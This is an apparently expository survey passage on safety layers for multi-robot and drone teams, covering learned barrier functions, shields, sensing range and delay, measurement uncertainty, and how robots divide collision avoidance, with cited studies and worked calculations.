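A barrier for cars or drones is hard to design by hand, so some researchers train a neural network to act as one. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the barrier network together with the policy. Their loss function penalises a barrier value h that is negative in a starting state, non-negative in a dangerous state, or falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

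Qin and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if every agent's h meets all three conditions in every state where they apply. Training checks the conditions only in sampled states. Another theorem bounds the error on new samples from the same distribution, but when the policy changes, the agents reach different states. They reduce this mismatch by collecting new data after each update, and they state that they cannot guarantee complete safety.

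GCBF+, from Zhang and colleagues, extends the proof to teams of any size. Each agent's h depends only on what lies within its sensing radius, and a neighbour's influence fades smoothly to zero at the edge of that radius. An agent coming into view therefore causes no sudden jump in h, and adding agents outside the radius does not change it. If one function h satisfies the barrier condition around every agent, it certifies a team of 1,000 as well as a team of 8.

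Training h requires examples of states from which the agents can keep avoiding collisions. To find them, GCBF+ simulates the current policy further, for 32 steps in most of its environments, and labels a state safe only if no collision follows. It labels states already in collision unsafe and leaves the rest unlabeled. When Zhang and colleagues cut the simulation to 4 steps, the safety rate dropped.

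Zhang and colleagues did not verify that the trained network is a valid barrier, and they consider such verification difficult, if not impossible, so the evidence for its safety is empirical. After training with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, they simulated 1,024 agents among 128 obstacles. More than 98% of the agents reached their goals without a collision, but about 20 may have collided or failed to arrive. Across all tests with more than 1,000 agents, they report a safety rate above 80%, which could mean up to 200 agents in collisions. Six real drones swapped places 32 times without touching, which is consistent with a collision rate of up to 8.9% per trial.

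These percentages should be compared with care, because Zhang and colleagues count the agents that never collide during a run, while Qin and colleagues measure the share of time that agents spend in safe states. An agent that has one brief collision counts as a failure under the first measure but barely lowers the second.

Later work makes the networks easier to train but doesn't close the gap in the proof. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, build the problem's symmetries into the network. If the whole scene rotates, the chosen action rotates with it, so the network has to learn each situation only once. But they assume that the robots can see far enough for a safe solution to exist whenever an obstacle appears.

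A learned barrier is therefore not a safety floor in the sense used here. In GCBF+, the deployed robot runs a learned policy directly, and the optimisation that uses the barrier happens only during training. A filter built on the learned h would be only as reliable as the network.

### Shields with a permitted action in every state

Another way to deal with infeasibility is to check every state before the robots are deployed. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents on a grid. It treats safety as a game between the environment and the shield. A program computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the shield can keep the agents safe forever, whatever the environment does. During operation, the shield blocks any joint action that would leave this region. Because of how the region is defined, the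 agents always have a permitted action.

In the simplest example, two agents occupy neighbouring cells of a corridor. If the first plans to stay and the second plans to move into the first agent's cell, the shield makes the second agent stay too. It does not change the first agent's action, because it corrects as few agents as possible.

The computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one shield covering more than two agents. Their *factored* shields divide the map into hand-chosen blocks, such as 3 by 3 cells, each with its own shield. An agent can cross from one block to another only if both shields allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is.

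With factored shields, four agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes in either of two layouts. Without shields, they had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in the other.

The proof applies to a simplified model in which an agent can always stay in its cell. Momentum can carry a drone out of its cell, so its designers would have to add speed to the model, which would make the game much larger.

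Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous positions and actions. Before deployment, a program checks whether the safety rules are *realizable*:

for every observation o and every memory state m, there is an action a that satisfies all the rules.

The memory matters because some rules refer to the past. In the navigation test, one set of rules stops a wheeled robot from turning or driving into anything its laser scanner detects. Another forbids it to repeat a recent action in the same place, so that it doesn't move back and forth forever. Each set makes sense alone, but together they can leave the robot with no permitted action.

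Testing can miss such conflicts. With one combination of settings, the robot never ran out of permitted actions in 500 episodes, but the realizability check proved that it could. Five hundred episodes without a conflict are still consistent with a conflict rate of up to 0.6% per episode, whereas the check covers every state in the model.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues also tested four agents that had to cross a shared space. The policies had not been trained to avoid collisions, and 35% to 49% of runs ended in one. With the shield, no runs ended in a collision, and success rates rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. These agents saw the whole scene, but in the navigation test, a policy without access to the laser readings still collided in about 1% of shielded runs because the shield's laser beams could miss an obstacle.

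Realizability means that the rules never contradict each other. Whether obeying them prevents every collision depends on how accurately they describe the robot's motion and surroundings. Computing a replacement action quickly enough also remains an open problem, so the robot may not find a permitted action before the next command is due, even if one exists.

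## What the guarantee loses when agents cannot see everything

The layers described so far use the positions of a robot's neighbours, and most also use the neighbours' velocities. The safety proofs apply to the scene as the sensors measure it. If a neighbour is out of range, behind a corner or 10 cm from its measured position, an action that is safe in the measured scene may be unsafe in the real one.

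Engineers usually fix such a failure by replacing the missing measurement with a bound on its possible values. The robot then has to stay safe for every value within the bound, so it moves more slowly or keeps more distance. The bound has to be based on other information, such as the known top speed of the other machines, and the guarantee fails if the bound is wrong.

### Seeing a neighbour in time to stop

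The proof of reciprocal avoidance assumes that a robot knows about every neighbour it could hit within the time horizon. A sensor with limited range breaks this assumption, because a neighbour may first appear too late for the robots to stop.

Suppose two robots approach head-on, each at speed v and with maximum deceleration a. Let L be the delay between the moment a neighbour comes into range and the moment the brakes start to work. Each robot travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so together they use up twice that sum. When they stop, their centres must still be at least the combined radius R apart. They therefore have to see each other at a distance of

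d = R + 2(vL + v²/(2a)).

In the crossing test of Gadipudi and colleagues, R is 0.3 m, v is 2 m/s, a is 6 m/s² and L is one control period of 0.05 s. The required sensing range is therefore 0.3 + 2(0.1 + 0.33), or about 1.17 m. The robots can sense to at least 2.5 m, which is more than they need.

Two robots in open space need less distance because they can dodge instead of stopping. If they detect each other at 2.5 m, the reciprocal rule requires each to change its velocity by only 0.24 m/s, which takes 0.04 seconds. But in a crowd, other robots may block both sides, so a guarantee must use the stopping distance. The formula also assumes that both robots brake. If the neighbour keeps coming at 2 m/s, the robot needs the 1.20 m gap calculated earlier for passive safety, or 1.50 m between centres.

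Delay breaks a different assumption, that measurements are current and commands take effect at once. In NavRL++, Xu and colleagues allow for observations up to 0.1 seconds old and commands that arrive up to 0.04 seconds late, based on measurements and estimates from their own robots. Two robots closing at 4 m/s come 40 cm nearer in 0.1 seconds. A robot can correct for most of this by using each neighbour's last measured velocity to estimate its current position. The remaining error comes from any change in the neighbour's velocity since the measurement. If the neighbour can accelerate at up to 6 m/s², the error after 0.1 seconds is at most 3 cm in position and 0.6 m/s in velocity.

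Extrapolation doesn't make the robot's own brakes act sooner, so L must still include the full delay. The table shows the distance at which two robots from the crossing test must see each other, first with the control period alone and then with both of these delays added.

| Speed of each robot | Delay of 0.05 s | Delay of 0.19 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.57 m | 0.85 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.17 m | 1.73 m |
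| 3 m/s | 2.10 m | 2.94 m |
| 4 m/s | 3.37 m | 4.49 m |

With a range of 2.5 m, the longer delay lowers the highest safe speed from about 3.3 m/s to 2.7 m/s. Engineers can buy a better sensor or a faster computer, or they can cap the speed, which adds no expense but makes trips longer.

### Pointing the sensor where the robot is going

A long sensor range does not help a drone avoid obstacles outside the sensor's field of view. *SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of drones that map unknown spaces, each with a sensor covering 70 degrees. To map quickly, a drone turns its sensor towards the largest unseen area, which may not be in its direction of flight. It can then fly sideways into an obstacle that its collision-avoidance layer has no data about.

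Their remedy is a filter that controls where the sensor points. It finds the first point on the planned path where the space already seen to be free comes to an end, and calculates the margin

h = s − v²/(2a) − vθ/ω,

where s is the distance along the path to that point, v is the drone's top speed, θ is the angle by which the point lies outside the field of view, and ω is the fastest rate at which the drone can turn. The last term is the distance the drone could cover while it turns to look.

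In the simulations, v is 1.5 m/s and a is 2 m/s², so the braking distance is 0.56 m. If the point is 45 degrees outside the field of view and the drone can turn at 90 degrees per second, it needs half a second to turn and may travel 0.75 m in that time. It therefore has to start turning at least 1.31 m before the point.

In each control period, the filter simulates plans in which the drone keeps mapping for up to 1.3 seconds and then turns its sensor towards the direction of flight. If the margin stays non-negative for at least one of these plans, the drone keeps mapping. Otherwise it turns the sensor at once. Turning the sensor is a backup manoeuvre, like the braking manoeuvres described earlier, but it preserves the drone's ability to see. A second filter, built on barrier functions, corrects the drone's acceleration.

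The accompanying theorem rules out collisions with obstacles that were hidden at the start, provided they stand still. It requires the sensor to classify everything in view correctly and to reach at least one braking distance beyond the safety radius. It also assumes that the barrier constraints always leave a permitted acceleration, which is the feasibility problem again. The drones share their positions by radio, so the theorem does not need to cover hidden neighbours.

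Kim, Kumar and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials for each of six combinations of team size and goal-assignment method. With the filter, all 600 trials ended with a finished map and no collision, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.5%. When three drones always turned their sensors towards unseen space, every trial under one assignment method and 41% under the other ended in a collision. When the sensors always faced the direction of flight, no drones collided, but no team finished in time. A single drone took 29% longer to map with the filter than when it always looked at unseen space under one method, and 6% longer under the other.

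Even with the filter, each drone in a team of three entered unseen space about four times per trial under one of the methods. Kim, Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the length of the time steps and to a simplified map. The margin also applies only to the centre line of the path, so a drone can keep the margin and still touch unseen space at its side.

They then flew two small drones around an obstacle that neither had in its map at the start. A drone that turned its sensor at a constant rate hit the obstacle. The other drone had already detected it, but the drones did not share obstacle data. With the filter, the drones avoided the obstacle. However, the modelled sensor reached only 0.25 m, and the theorem requires about 0.98 m at the drones' top speed, so the flight is evidence that the program works but does not test the theorem.

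### Assuming a hidden robot at every unseen edge

A wall or a parked machine can hide a moving neighbour that is well within range. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) handles this for self-driving cars by assuming there is an unseen vehicle at every relevant edge of the visible area.

The car first outlines the area it can see, which extends up to 50 m in the simulations. Wherever this outline crosses a lane from which traffic could reach the car's route, the method places an imaginary vehicle. This vehicle may be anywhere along that part of the outline, with any heading and speed within set limits.

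The method then calculates everywhere the imaginary vehicle could be at each later moment. If a vehicle's starting position and velocity are known and its acceleration is at most a, then after t seconds it must be within a circle of radius ½at² around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The method draws a polygon containing these circles for every possible starting position, heading and speed. It also calculates which part of its lane the vehicle could reach at, say, 110% of the speed limit, and keeps only the area where the two overlap.

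As with the backup manoeuvres described earlier, the car follows its intended path only while an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all these areas remains available. Otherwise, it carries out the last emergency manoeuvre that passed the check.

To do this, the car needs a map with lanes and traffic rules, its own position on that map, and reliable information about which areas it cannot see. Orzechowski and colleagues use the traffic rules to leave out many edges, such as those on lanes without right of way. Leaving out a relevant edge breaks the guarantee, while including an irrelevant one only adds computing time. In a warehouse without lanes, almost every unseen edge would be relevant.

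Velocity obstacles cannot account for an imaginary robot so easily. If its speed may be anything up to 2 m/s, it could head straight for robot A, whatever A does. With a 5-second horizon and a blind corner half a metre away, even zero velocity would lie inside the velocity obstacle, and A could escape only by retreating at nearly full speed. The collision-avoidance layer must therefore either provide a weaker guarantee against hidden robots or rely on them to brake too.

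The table shows how fast a robot from the crossing test may drive toward a blind corner under each approach. In the middle column, a hidden robot comes out at 2 m/s without braking, and the first robot only has to be at rest by the time it is hit. In the last column, every robot obeys the same speed limit near the corner and brakes when it sees another.

| Clear floor before the unseen edge | Passive safety | No contact, if all robots cooperate |
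|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.88 m/s | 1.46 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 1.71 m/s | 2 m/s (full speed) |

Cooperation lets the robots move faster and gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires all robots to follow a shared rule before they have any evidence that others are there.

### Margins for noisy measurements

The proof of the reciprocal rule also assumes exact positions and velocities. The simplest way to compensate for measurement errors is to calculate with larger radii. In the earlier head-on example, adding 10 cm to the combined radius would have made up for the 10 cm position error.

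Velocity errors require a larger safety margin because their effect grows with time. The two discs in that example pass each other after 2 seconds, so an error of 0.1 m/s in the relative velocity would shift the passing point by up to 20 cm. Recalculating often reduces this shift, but a robot that estimates velocity from successive noisy positions gets a poor estimate just when a neighbour starts to turn.

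Some methods avoid the problem by using only positions. A robot's *Voronoi cell* is the set of points closer to it than to any other robot. These cells do not overlap, so if each robot shrinks its cell by its own radius and stays within what is left, the robots never touch, whatever their velocities.

Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells*, extend this to positions with Gaussian errors, meaning errors that follow the bell curve. A line separates each pair of robots, halfway between them if their errors are equally large. Each robot keeps its estimated centre at least

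r + zσ

from the line, where r is its radius, σ is the standard deviation of its position error, and z depends on the acceptable risk δ. The method chooses z so that each robot stays on its own side with probability √(1 − δ). The probability that both do so is then 1 − δ. With δ = 5%, z is about 1.95, so an error of 4 cm calls for a margin of 7.8 cm.

Zhu and colleagues simulated up to 32 robots with a radius of 20 cm crossing a circle, with ten runs for each team size. When they used ordinary Voronoi cells and enlarged the radii by 10%, an average of 28% of the robots in the largest team collided. Doubling the radii prevented all collisions. The uncertainty-aware cells did too, and they shortened the robots' paths by 10% and the crossing time by 14% compared with the doubled radii.

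The comparison doesn't test an intermediate enlargement of the radii. A margin of 7.8 cm is 39% of the radius, and enlarging the radii by about that much might have worked just as well. Zhu and colleagues point out that a suitable enlargement gives identical results if every robot has the same error in all directions. Their method's advantage is that it calculates the margin and adapts it when errors differ.

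The method assumes that a robot and its neighbour agree on where the neighbour most likely is, although they do not communicate. Without the extra margin, robots that are not touching always have somewhere to go within their cells. Adding the margin can leave a cell empty, in which case the robot slows down. Zhu and colleagues rarely saw this happen, but the proof does not cover it. For robots with limited acceleration, they add a margin for braking that they describe as heuristic.

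### Why a small risk per step is not a floor

The risk δ, like the probability bound of Gadipudi and colleagues, applies to one pair of robots at one time step, so it accumulates over a run. With a control period of 50 ms, a minute contains 1,200 steps. If the steps are independent, a risk of 0.001 per step gives the pair a 70% chance of at least one collision in that minute.

The steps are not independent, because a sensor that is wrong now will probably still be wrong 50 ms later. If each error lasted a second, a minute would contain only 60 separate chances of a collision, and the total risk would be 5.8%. Robots also spend most of their time well away from the edges of their cells. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues consider the sum of the risks over all steps much too pessimistic and apply their threshold to each step separately.

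Their own tests show that the threshold is a poor guide to the collision rate. With δ set at 5%, 10% or 20%, they saw no collisions. At 30%, an average of 69% of the robots in a team of 32 collided, which an engineer who had tested only the lower settings would have had no reason to expect. With the 6 cm position error used in these tests, raising δ from 20% to 30% narrows the margin only from 7.5 to 5.9 cm.

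Engineers could instead choose a δ small enough to keep the total risk over all steps acceptable. An eight-hour shift has 576,000 steps, so keeping the total risk for one pair below 1% would require a δ of about 0.000000017. For an error of 4 cm, the formula then gives a margin of just under 23 cm, about three times the margin for 5%. Many places have room for this margin, but it relies on the bell curve being accurate out to 5.6 standard deviations. Checking that directly would take more than a hundred million independent measurements, and real sensors occasionally produce large errors, such as those caused by reflections, that don't follow a bell curve.

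### Bounding a neighbour's position and next move

A hard bound on position error keeps risk from accumulating. In *Fast Reciprocal Collision Avoidance Under Measurement Uncertainty* (Angeris, Shah and Schwager, 2019), each robot keeps a set of possible positions for every neighbour, and the guarantee holds as long as the true position lies inside that set. The robot may move only to points closer to its own position than to any point in any set. If it knows a neighbour's position to within 10 cm, the boundary of the region it may move in is 5 cm closer to it than if it knew the position exactly.

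If A moves to a point that is closer to A than to any possible position of B, that point is also closer to A than to B's true position. By the same argument, B's destination is closer to B than to A's true position. The line halfway between the true positions therefore separates the two destinations, even if the robots' estimates of each other's positions are quite different. The method enlarges the sets of possible positions to allow for the robots' size.

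If a robot's uncertainty is so great that a neighbour's set includes the robot's own position, the robot has no permitted point to move to and stays where it is. This is safe because the neighbours' moves keep clear of it. Angeris and colleagues report a computing time of about 18 milliseconds for 100 obstacles in three dimensions.

This method also addresses the last failure, where a robot can't know what its neighbour will do next. The reciprocal rule assumes that neighbours hold their chosen velocities until the next check. With this method, B may go anywhere on its own side of the line, so A doesn't have to predict B's velocity. The guarantee still requires every robot to follow the rule and assumes that robots can stop instantly.

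Robots with limited brakes would have to be able to stop on their own side of the line, so ignoring each other's velocities can force them to keep a larger gap. A robot from the crossing test that follows another at 2 m/s needs 0.43 m to react and stop. This distance has to fit into half of the gap, so the robot must stay at least 0.87 m behind. A velocity-obstacle layer would let it follow much more closely, because the two robots are not moving relative to each other. Following that closely is safe only if the robot in front does not brake suddenly.

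Alternatively, the robot can keep using its neighbours' velocities but add a bound on how much they can change. By the ½at² formula, a neighbour that can accelerate at 6 m/s² may be 0.75 cm from its predicted position after one control period, but 75 cm from it after half a second. The robot can easily allow for the error over one period. Over a horizon of several seconds, the neighbour could be anywhere in the arena, so the robot must be able to stop in much less time than that.

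How often a set actually contains the neighbour depends on the sensor. Angeris and colleagues suggest that, in practice, the set could come from a region that contains the neighbour with high probability. Each step then carries some risk again, and that risk accumulates over time.

### When the sensor misses an obstacle altogether

A margin around an obstacle's measured position doesn't help if the obstacle isn't detected. In their tests of NavRL++, Xu and colleagues compared the effect of missed detections with that of other disturbances. They tested a policy trained in a simulator with perfect data at three densities of static and moving obstacles. To simulate missed detections, they removed moving obstacles from the policy's input with a probability of 30%, a deliberately cautious estimate of how often real perception fails.

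| Disturbance | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Missed detections | More than 5 percentage points at every density |
| Noise, delays or altered motor response, each alone | About 1 to 3 points |
| All disturbances together | More than 10 points, and more than 15 at the highest density |

Missed detections had the worst effect. The disturbances combined made the robot's commands about 2.5 times as jerky as in the undisturbed simulator.

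Training on disturbed data recovered part of the loss for a network that receives two seconds of past observations. With all disturbances present, it raised the success rate among moving obstacles by 6 to 7.5 percentage points, to between 84% and 92%. An older type of network, which receives only current observations, did not improve among moving obstacles, and its success rate among static obstacles fell from 99% to around 70%.

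A likely reason is that a network with a memory can keep avoiding a pedestrian who briefly disappears from the data. If each observation independently has a 30% chance of missing an obstacle, four misses in a row happen less than 1% of the time. But real misses often persist. A detector that fails to recognise a person carrying a large box may fail for as long as the person carries it, and two seconds of history would not help.

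A safety filter cannot make up for missing observations if it uses the same data as the policy. In NavRL++, a single perception module supplies both the policy and the velocity-obstacle shield. If the module misses a pedestrian, the shield has no half-plane constraint for them and will not block a velocity that leads to a collision. The filter's proof still holds, because it covers only obstacles in the input. This weakens the main argument for a fixed layer, because the layer protects against errors in the policy's decisions but not against perception errors that it shares with the policy.

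The usual remedy for missed obstacles is to add a second detector with a different sensor, which is also the idea behind *Synergistic Simplex*. If two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 0.25% of the time. But if 1% of obstacles are glass doors that neither can detect, both miss at least 1% of obstacles. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the detectors fail together, because they cannot calculate it from the two separate failure rates.

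### Shields that keep track of what an agent cannot see

Shields on a grid can deal with hidden information by keeping a list of every state the agent might be in. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) do this for a single agent in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, and call the list the *belief support*. After each action, the program replaces every state on the list with all the states that could follow it, then deletes those that do not fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state that remains.

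For example, suppose an agent in a corridor knows it is in cell 3 or cell 4, that cell 5 is a trap, and that a step may carry it one or two cells. A step to the right could end in the trap from either cell, so the shield blocks it. Planning for the imaginary vehicle at a blind corner applies the same principle to continuous positions.

The designers need to know which movements are possible, but not how likely each one is. If the agent can sometimes slide three cells and the model allows for only two, the guarantee fails. Carr and colleagues state that a shielded agent may break its safety rules if the model's possible transitions do not match the real ones.

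The computation can also grow exponentially, because a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists. For a 16 by 16 grid with traps, Carr and colleagues needed 1 hour and 45 minutes to compute a single shield. Splitting the map into parts with separate shields reduced this to 25 minutes. For a 20 by 20 grid, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, while computing the separate shields took 27 minutes. The program does this work before deployment but may have to repeat it if the building changes.

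With several agents, each has its own list, and none knows what the others have observed. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) presents a program that computes a separate shield for each agent in a team that does not communicate. The program gives each agent a set of actions, chosen so that any combination of the agents' choices is safe. The half-planes of the reciprocal rule do the same for velocities. To find the sets, the program needs the possible transitions, what each agent would observe in every state, and the states in which the team might start. The designers must also specify which sequences of joint states they consider safe.

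This can replace sensing altogether in simple cases. In one example, two blind agents start from known positions. The program turns a safe sequence of joint states into a timetable, and each agent reaches its target by counting steps. A model checker, which examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that the agents never collide or run out of permitted actions.

Agents that see too little may have no action that is certain to be safe. Yang and Yoshida tested their most permissive shield with agents that chose at random among the permitted actions. The table gives the results for a 4-by-4 grid with nine blocked cells. The shielded agents never collided in these tests, whereas two unshielded agents collided in 73% of runs and three in 97%.

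| Agents | How far each can see | Runs in which the shield had no safe action to offer | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | Nothing | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41% | 26% |

A more cautious shield never ran out of actions, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs on this grid. With three agents, seeing one cell farther helped far more than caution, reducing the permissive shield's failures from 41% to 2%. When the permissive shield fails, even staying put may be unsafe, because another agent could be about to enter the same cell.

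## Whether separately filtered agents stay safe and keep moving together

A safety filter controls one robot, but whether two robots collide depends on both. The proof of the reciprocal rule adds robot A's half of a velocity change to robot B's half, so it guarantees A's safety only if B makes its half of the change. Even if every robot does this, the team may stop moving, because none of these proofs guarantees progress.

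### When only one robot does its half

In the head-on example, if both discs follow the reciprocal rule, their centres pass 1 m apart, which is just enough to avoid a collision. If only A follows it and both then hold their velocities, the centres would pass about 0.50 m apart, so the discs collide.

Robots rarely hold a velocity for that long. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues, 2014) analyses what happens if A keeps recalculating. At each new decision, the relative velocity is still inside the velocity obstacle, so A makes half of the remaining change, which roughly halves the shortfall in the passing distance. The predicted distance rises from 0.50 m to 0.75 m, then to 0.87 m, and reaches 0.97 m after five decisions, or a quarter of a second with a control period of 0.05 seconds. The distance never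 quite reaches 1 m, so Conroy and colleagues suggest calculating with slightly larger radii. A ends up turning about 29 degrees, twice its share.

If robot B does not do its half of the avoidance, robot A can make up for it by recalculating only if A has enough decisions left before contact, B holds its velocity while A adjusts, and there is free space on the side A turns to. None of these conditions is necessary when both robots do their halves.

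### When the robots choose opposite sides

As described earlier, if A turns to its left and B to its right, they still collide after 1.6 seconds, even though each change is exactly the right size.

The rule works if the changes the two robots calculate, u_A and u_B, point in opposite directions. It fails if they point roughly the same way, so that u_A · u_B is positive. This can happen in a nearly head-on approach, where a small measurement error decides which side looks closer. The robots may then repeatedly move to the same side and correct themselves, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. Conroy and colleagues call this a *reciprocal dance*.

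In 108 trials, human operators flew two small drones straight at each other by holding the joysticks forward. Each drone located the other with its own camera, and the reciprocal rule corrected the operators' commands. The drones passed smoothly in 74 trials and danced in 28. In the other 6, one drone failed to track the other and flew straight on. No drones collided, which is consistent with collision rates of up to 2.7% overall, 10% in the trials with a dance, and 39% in those with an unresponsive drone.

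Most reciprocal dances ended after one wrong move. The drones judged distance from the apparent size of a tag, so their measurements improved as they approached. If each choice of side were an independent coin toss, five opposite choices in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. But a persistent error, such as one caused by a slightly crooked camera, can produce the same wrong choice every time. Conroy and colleagues point out that allowing for sensor noise cannot rule out these dances unless the robots also coordinate or communicate.

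### Dividing the work

Any split of the avoidance, equal or not, protects a pair of robots as long as their shares add up to the whole velocity change, but shares that the robots choose separately may not add up. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) calls equal shares unrealistic. Its fuzzy logic controller, a set of hand-written rules with gradual thresholds, sets a robot's share at each step from the neighbour's velocity, acceleration and distance. If the controllers in the head-on example each left 70% of the avoiding to the other disc, each disc would do 30%, and their centres would pass only 0.60 m apart.

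One robot can also take full responsibility for avoiding a collision. *Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Mobile Robots using Dynamic Vortex Potential Fields* (2022) proves for its own steering rule that a single robot can avoid a neighbour that stands still or moves at constant velocity. Two robots still have to know which of them should give way, or they weave from side to side as described earlier. Agents weaved like this in *NH-TTC* (2019), a method that searches for collision-free controls, when both took full responsibility.

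*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) describes an auction that decides which robot in a pair gives way. Each robot calculates the smallest change to its preferred acceleration that would satisfy the pair's barrier constraint, and bids the square of that change. Neighbours exchange bids by radio, and the robot with the lower bid enforces the constraint, up to a limit on how many neighbours one robot can take on. If neither can meet the constraint within its acceleration limit, both enforce it temporarily. The auction leaves each robot with fewer constraints to satisfy at once, which makes conflicts less likely.

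The scheme aims to give every active pair at least one enforcing robot, but that alone does not keep the pair apart. A robot with a radio link to its neighbour assumes that the neighbour will accelerate away as hard as it does. Suppose two robots must together reduce their closing speed at 2 m/s². The auction winner brakes at 1 m/s² and leaves the rest to the loser, which the auction has just released from the constraint. To fix this, the winner would have to make the whole change and the loser would have to commit to not accelerating towards it. Autenrieb and Spiller show simulations with 3, 8 and 20 agents but give no collision counts.

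Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, choose the shares so that every robot can meet all of its own. They write a pair's barrier constraint as

b + G₁·u₁ + G₂·u₂ ≥ 0,

where u₁ and u₂ are the robots' actions, G₁ and G₂ describe how these actions affect the barrier, and b covers everything else. The robots receive the separate constraints

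θb + G₁·u₁ ≥ 0 and (1 − θ)b + G₂·u₂ ≥ 0.

These add up to the original for any share θ between 0 and 1, so the share can change at every step without affecting the barrier proof. However, the share does affect whether each robot has a permitted action. In the earlier example with acceleration limits, robot A stood between B and C, and both closing speeds had to fall at 0.5 m/s². Splitting the responsibility equally required A to accelerate in two directions at once. If B and C take full responsibility, each brakes at 0.5 m/s² and A can stand still.

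A linear program chooses the shares that maximize the smallest margin of any robot. If that margin is non-negative, every robot has a permitted action. If it is negative, no division gives every robot one, and the robots apply the actions computed by the program, which come as close as possible to meeting the constraints. The program takes every robot's state as input, so a central computer must collect the states, but it sends back only the shares.

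Sah and Keshavan simulated teams of 6 to 12 vehicles in a crowded square. The vehicles could accelerate only along their heading, which makes conflicts more likely. The table shows results for vehicles of unequal strength, with 160 runs per method.

| Division | Steps in which some robot had no permitted action | Runs that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 51% | 118 |
| Shares in proportion to strength | 49% | 121 |
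| Optimised shares | 6% | 24 |

A central filter that chose all the actions together still found no solution in 5.6% of steps, so dividing the work among agents does not cause most of the remaining conflicts. Even with the best shares, 15% of runs were unsafe. The calculation covers only the present moment, and a division that works now can lead the team into a state where no division works.

The next table compares what each method requires and guarantees.

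| Division | What the robots must communicate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | Nothing, if their measurements agree | The pair stays apart if both do their half |
| One robot does everything | Which robot gives way, unless they know in advance | The pair stays apart if the other robot holds its velocity |
| Auction | Bids for each nearby pair | At least one robot enforces each constraint, but the pair's safety also depends on what the other does |
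| Optimised shares | All states to one computer, and shares back | The barrier holds whenever every robot can meet its shares |

### Neighbours that do not follow the rule

A shared building may contain another company's robots, a robot with a broken sensor or, in the worst case, one that someone is steering into the others. A robot can still guarantee passive safety by itself against all of these if it knows their top speed and keeps the gap calculated earlier (1.20 m in the crossing test).

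A robot that keeps some braking power in reserve can tolerate a neighbour that does only part of its share. Butler and Paré (2024), in *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, calculate how large a shortfall is safe. In their framework, agents ask their neighbours for help in staying safe, and a neighbour's non-compliance is the amount by which its help falls short of the request. An agent stays safe as long as its neighbours' total shortfall is no larger than the difference between what it could do for itself and what it had planned to do.

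The same accounting works for two discs whose braking must total 2 m/s². If each plans to brake at 1 m/s² and A can manage 1.5, A has 0.5 in reserve and can cope with a B that brakes at only 0.5 m/s². A must notice the shortfall in time, and a second neighbour that braked too little would draw on the same reserve. Butler and Paré tested the idea on a simulated epidemic in three connected populations, not on robots. When they suddenly weakened the control measures, all three populations stayed within their infection limits if the agents had kept a reserve, but one exceeded its limit if they had not. To keep a reserve, each agent has to ask more of its neighbours. Butler and Paré analyse agents that fail to help, and leave malicious ones to future work.

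A robot can estimate a neighbour's share of the avoidance from its behaviour instead of assuming a fixed share. *AVOCADO* (2024), a velocity-obstacle method, estimates each neighbour's degree of cooperation from 0 (ignores the robot) to 1 (does all the avoiding) and updates the estimate as they move. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, learn the shares of human drivers from recorded traffic. They define a driver's responsibility as willingness to deviate from the desired action, and their model predicts a range of possible shares because people vary. Such estimates can prevent many awkward encounters, but they don't guarantee safety, because a neighbour that has cooperated so far may stop cooperating at any moment.

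A robot that never gives way can also take advantage of those that do. In the head-on example, B keeps its course and A makes the whole detour. The effect is stronger in a corridor too narrow for passing. Suppose B approaches a stationary A at 1 m/s from 3 m away, with a time horizon of 5 seconds. The velocity obstacle permits a closing speed of only 0.6 m/s at that gap, so A soon backs away at about 0.4 m/s. As the gap shrinks, A has to retreat faster. After 5 seconds, B has driven A back about 3.1 m without touching it, and A is retreating at 0.78 m/s. If a wall or another robot is behind A, A's constraints will eventually conflict.

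The shared barrier described earlier would have let A stand still until B hit it. The designer has to decide whether a robot should yield to an aggressor for as long as it can or stop and risk being struck.

### Safe but not moving

In a *deadlock*, every robot is safe but none can make progress. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) defines it as a state in which the filter's output is zero although the robot is not at its goal and its own controller still commands it to move.

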